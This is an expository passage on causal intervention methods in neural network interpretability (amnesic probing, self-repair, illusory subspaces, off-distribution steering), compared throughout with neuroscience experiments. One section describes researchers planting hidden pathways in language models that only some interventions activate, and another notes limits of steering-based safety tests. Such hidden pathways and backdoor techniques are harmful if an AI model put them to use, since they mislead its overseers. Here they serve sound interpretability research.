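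McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe analysing an artificial network as almost the opposite of most real-world causal analysis. Researchers know every connection in the network, but its billions of parameters have no obvious meaning. Neuroscientists could stimulate area MT only crudely, but they knew from decades of recordings that the neurons they stimulated represented a direction of motion. Someone who adds a vector to a language model knows its values very precisely but may be wrong about what it represents.

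Exact repetition also has a drawback. Kiani and Shadlen could show a monkey identical dots repeatedly and test whether random variation in its brain activity predicted its bets. A network given the same input has no such variation, because random sampling happens only after the last layer, when the model picks a token. Researchers therefore have to compare different questions, which also differ in difficulty and topic.

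### Information that the network does not use

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network uses the information that a decoder can find in it, by removing a property from the network's activity and checking whether its behaviour changed. The network was BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides.

To remove a property, they trained a linear decoder for it and deleted the directions the decoder relied on. If *h* is the activity and *w* is one such direction, with length 1, the cleaned activity is

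*h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

They then kept training new decoders on what was left and deleting their directions, until no linear decoder did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting directions can damage the model regardless of what the directions represent, so as a control they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

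| Property removed | Decoder accuracy beforehand | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A decoder could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% by guessing, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, decoder accuracy was unrelated to how much removing the property mattered.

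The phrase result is harder to interpret than it seems, because the input in this test included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT was mostly copying. When the word was hidden, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% after removing phrase starts and to 56.2% after removing phrase ends. Both drops are small but larger than those from removing random directions, which lowered accuracy by less than half a point in each case. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it can't copy the word.

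The method can also fail to remove what it targets. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, scored several methods on completeness, meaning how fully they change the targeted property, and selectivity, meaning how little they change anything else. They altered BERT's information about whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, then used separately trained decoders to look for changes in that property and in the number of another noun. Their overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two:

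reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

| Method, applied in the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the property, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Switching it to the other value, with the same kind of linear decoder | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Switching it with the best nonlinear method | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

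A completeness of 0.33 means that, on average, the independent decoder still gave one of the two options a probability of about 83%, when full removal should have left it at 50%. Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is the idea of removal itself. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives a real sentence with the other grammatical number, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so neither the network nor the decoder has been trained on such a state.

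This distinction applies to brains too. Applying current to MT had a natural equivalent in extra dot motion, but no display is equivalent to silencing MT. Muscimol removes the target signal thoroughly but also takes away everything else the neurons do, whereas amnesic probing spares more of the other information but leaves some of the target behind.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) extends these scores to a more recent model. It reports a switching method that was fully complete in Llama-3-8B and more reliable than three earlier methods on most grammar tests. All of these scores come from decoders, so they can miss side effects that nobody trained a decoder to detect. Separate decoders could similarly check whether steering a language model with a confidence vector also changes activity related to the question's topic or difficulty.

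### Repair within a single run

McGrath and colleagues had a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters complete 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts. An attention layer is the part of each of the model's layers that brings in information from earlier tokens. They then measured how much every later part of the network contributed to the score of the word the model had originally favoured.

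Later parts compensated in two ways. Another attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally lower the favoured word's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two effects together made up for about 70% of the loss.

Suppose a layer adds 2 to the score of "baseball", and later layers restore 70% of that when the layer is removed. The score then drops by only 0.6. Against a competing word whose score stays the same, the odds of "baseball" fall by a factor of 1.8 instead of 7.4, so the layer looks much less important than it was in the intact run.

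Analysing the first trials separately, which can reveal compensation in monkeys, does not help here because the repair is complete before the model produces a word. The suppression of MT with light, whose effect disappeared when the dots moved for longer, is a closer parallel than the gradual recovery after silencing LIP. In a network, however, researchers can remove a layer and block the repair by holding everything after that layer at the values from the original run. This gives the layer's direct effect, 2 in this example, while the ordinary measurement gives its total effect, 0.6. Doing the same in a brain would require fixing the activity of every neuron that receives signals from the silenced area.

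The comparison could help explain why removing Gemma's confidence signal after the answer only partly disrupted its ratings. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that other layers held the same information, or that other pathways compensated. If these layers or pathways contribute more after the removal than before, the network compensated; otherwise, the information was redundant.

It is odd that a network repairs damage that never occurs in normal use. This model did so even though it was trained without dropout, a method of randomly switching units off during training that some researchers had thought was responsible. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something related in undamaged runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between their contributions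 averaged about −0.2, which means that if the two contributions are equally long, the second layer undoes about a fifth of the first.

When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Removing a layer therefore also removes the reason for correcting it, and some apparent repair may be only the loss of that correction. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it cannot explain repair in every network. Patrawala and colleagues think it also helps explain why steering often requires adding a large vector, since the next layer may cancel part of it.

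### The right answer by the wrong route

When researchers copy a layer's activity from one run to another, they often copy only the part that lies along one direction. They use an optimiser to find a direction along which copying changes the output as intended. The best-known method is distributed alignment search. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that copying along such a direction can change the output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

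Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

so the output always equals the input. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third does all the work.

Suppose the network receives an input of 1, and activity from a run with an input of 5 is copied in, but only along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The intervention produces this output without changing the third unit, which carries the signal. The first unit supplies the difference between the runs, and the second passes it on to the output.

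They found a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives some milk to someone. They copied activity between sentences that differed in the order of the names, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name, Mary. They did this inside an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. The layer has 3,072 units but writes to a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in it cannot affect the layer's output.

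| Activity copied | Reduction in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction found by the optimiser | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that cannot | 0% |

Copying only the direction nearly halved the model's preference, although copying the whole layer slightly increased it. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers left out the part of the direction that has no influence by itself, as in the three-unit network. A direction found elsewhere in GPT-2, in the vector passed between layers, kept most of its effect under the same test.

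Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even good explanations can count as illusions by this definition, and that the cases found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit example partly supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that describing the same hidden layer in rotated coordinates would make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, but they argue that in a real network such a rotation would have to mix separate components, which makes the choice of coordinates less arbitrary.

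Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a test that doesn't require deciding which directions are genuine. They prove that if researchers split activity into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. In the three-unit network, copying the illusory direction changes the output by 4, copying the third unit changes it by 4, and copying the remaining direction changes it by −4. These effects sum to 4, the same as copying everything. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. For the GPT-2 layer, the effect of the rest should be roughly −55 percentage points.

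An optimiser rewarded for larger effects will find such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz had a small Qwen model judge film reviews, intervening on a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Training the direction to match the true effect, rather than to produce the largest possible one, removed most of the excess. They conclude that a larger learned effect is not stronger evidence, and recommend copying the whole state as a reference.

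By this standard, Kumaran and colleagues' swaps are among the safer confidence experiments, because they copied the whole vector at one position and involved no training. The researchers also didn't use an optimiser to select steering vectors for their effect.

Electrical stimulation can also produce the expected behaviour through an unintended route. The current in LIP may have worked partly by sending signals backwards along fibres to other areas, but that is an accident of anatomy. Neuroscientists do sometimes analyse only the sites where stimulation worked, as Ditterich and colleagues did with 15 of their 20. This selection is mild compared with that of an optimiser, which can try every direction in a space of thousands of dimensions.

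### Activity outside the normal range

Interventions can also create states that a network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc with a radius of 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc of normal states. Swapping a whole vector at one position could also create an unnatural state, because the surrounding positions still describe a different question.

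Researchers tested three common intervention methods in language models, and all three moved activity away from its normal distribution. Some of these departures are harmless because they have no effect on later layers. Others activate hidden pathways, or change behaviour in situations the researchers did not test.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost no steered state exactly matches a state that any prompt could produce. They compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by outside stimulation. They warn that if steering makes a model misbehave in a safety test, this does not show that a user could get the same result with a prompt. The theorem is little help in judging whether steering reveals how a model works, though, because prompts can produce only a countable set of states, and even a tiny push will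 almost surely miss them all.

Neuroscientists also don't require exact matching. Fetsch and colleagues showed that real dots changed choices and bets in nearly the same way as the current did, but not that the dots produced the same firing in every MT neuron. A similar control for a language model would compare steering towards low confidence with naturally harder questions, and check whether abstention, ratings and rechecking change in the same proportions.

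Researchers can also try to keep a model's internal states within their normal range when they intervene. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If a model's states for the days lie around a ring, a straight line from one day to another passes through the empty middle. Steering along the curve formed by the natural states produced outputs more like the model's usual ones than steering in a straight line did.

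Keeping an intervention close to normal activity does not guarantee that it works through the model's normal mechanisms, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026). Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they did not change the models' behaviour on those prompts, but some interventions activated them. By switching the pathways off and repeating an intervention, Liu and Chen could tell for certain whether its effect had depended on them.

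They then tested whether common measures of distance from normal activity could identify the interventions that had worked through the wrong mechanism. On a task in which the model chose between "he" and "she", two standard measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to normal activity than those that had worked through the right mechanism.

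A test further along the network did better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later unit within the range it showed in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The score was at least 0.82 when the planted pathway drove individual units outside their range. It dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. A more elaborate version of the test raised these lower scores somewhat, but not reliably.

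These results weaken one of Kumaran and colleagues' reassurances, because their check on how close the altered vectors stayed to ordinary activity uses the same general kind of measure.

It is unclear how often hidden pathways mislead researchers in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the optimiser from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their test would also have missed pathways that rely on abnormal combinations of individually normal values.

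Nobody can run this test in brains, because neuroscientists record too few neurons to know the normal range of activity in a whole brain area, let alone to keep every downstream neuron within that range.

### How far should neuroscience be the guide?

Some researchers want to borrow a great deal from research on brain damage. The title of *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) presents brain damage as a key to understanding language models, and the paper builds on studies that relate the location of patients' damage to the abilities they have lost. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on how hard it is to infer what a brain structure does from the effects of losing it, along with work on self-repair in networks.

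Interpretability researchers can also learn from statistical mistakes in neuroscience. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a well-known demonstration in which a brain scanner seemed to detect activity in a dead fish, because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for them. Analyses of artificial networks have had similar problems. Makelov and colleagues mention a popular method for explaining image classifiers that gave similar results for trained and untrained networks.

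McGrath and colleagues contrast artificial networks with brains, which neuroscientists can observe only in small part and change only roughly. Neuroscientists developed their methods under those limits. Researchers who can freeze every later layer of a network, or plant a false pathway and check which methods give wrong results, have little reason to limit themselves to removing a part and observing the effect. This supports making the study of artificial networks more independent of neuroscience. Ideas about mechanisms may not carry over either. Kumaran and colleagues use neuroscience's distinction between first-order confidence, which is read out from the evidence behind the decision, and second-order confidence, which comes from a separate evaluation. They favour the second-order account for Gemma, partly because altering the activity that produced its answer did not change its later confidence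 rating.

In a monkey, that would be good evidence for a separate evaluation. The dots have vanished by the time the monkey bets, so its brain must have stored any information about them that it still uses. A language model still has the question and its own answer in its input, and could extract much the same evidence again at a later position. The finding that answer probabilities explain little of the variation in ratings is more useful, because it doesn't depend on where the model stores the evidence.

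Neuroscience's rules for drawing conclusions from interventions seem to transfer to artificial networks better than its theories of confidence do. Researchers in both fields have to show that an intervention affected its target, that a similar intervention elsewhere did not have the same effect, and that any missing effect was not due to other parts of the system compensating. Neuroscientists could also test their own experimental designs on a network whose pathways they already know. For example, they could silence one of two redundant confidence signals and see how often their usual reasoning leads to the right conclusion.
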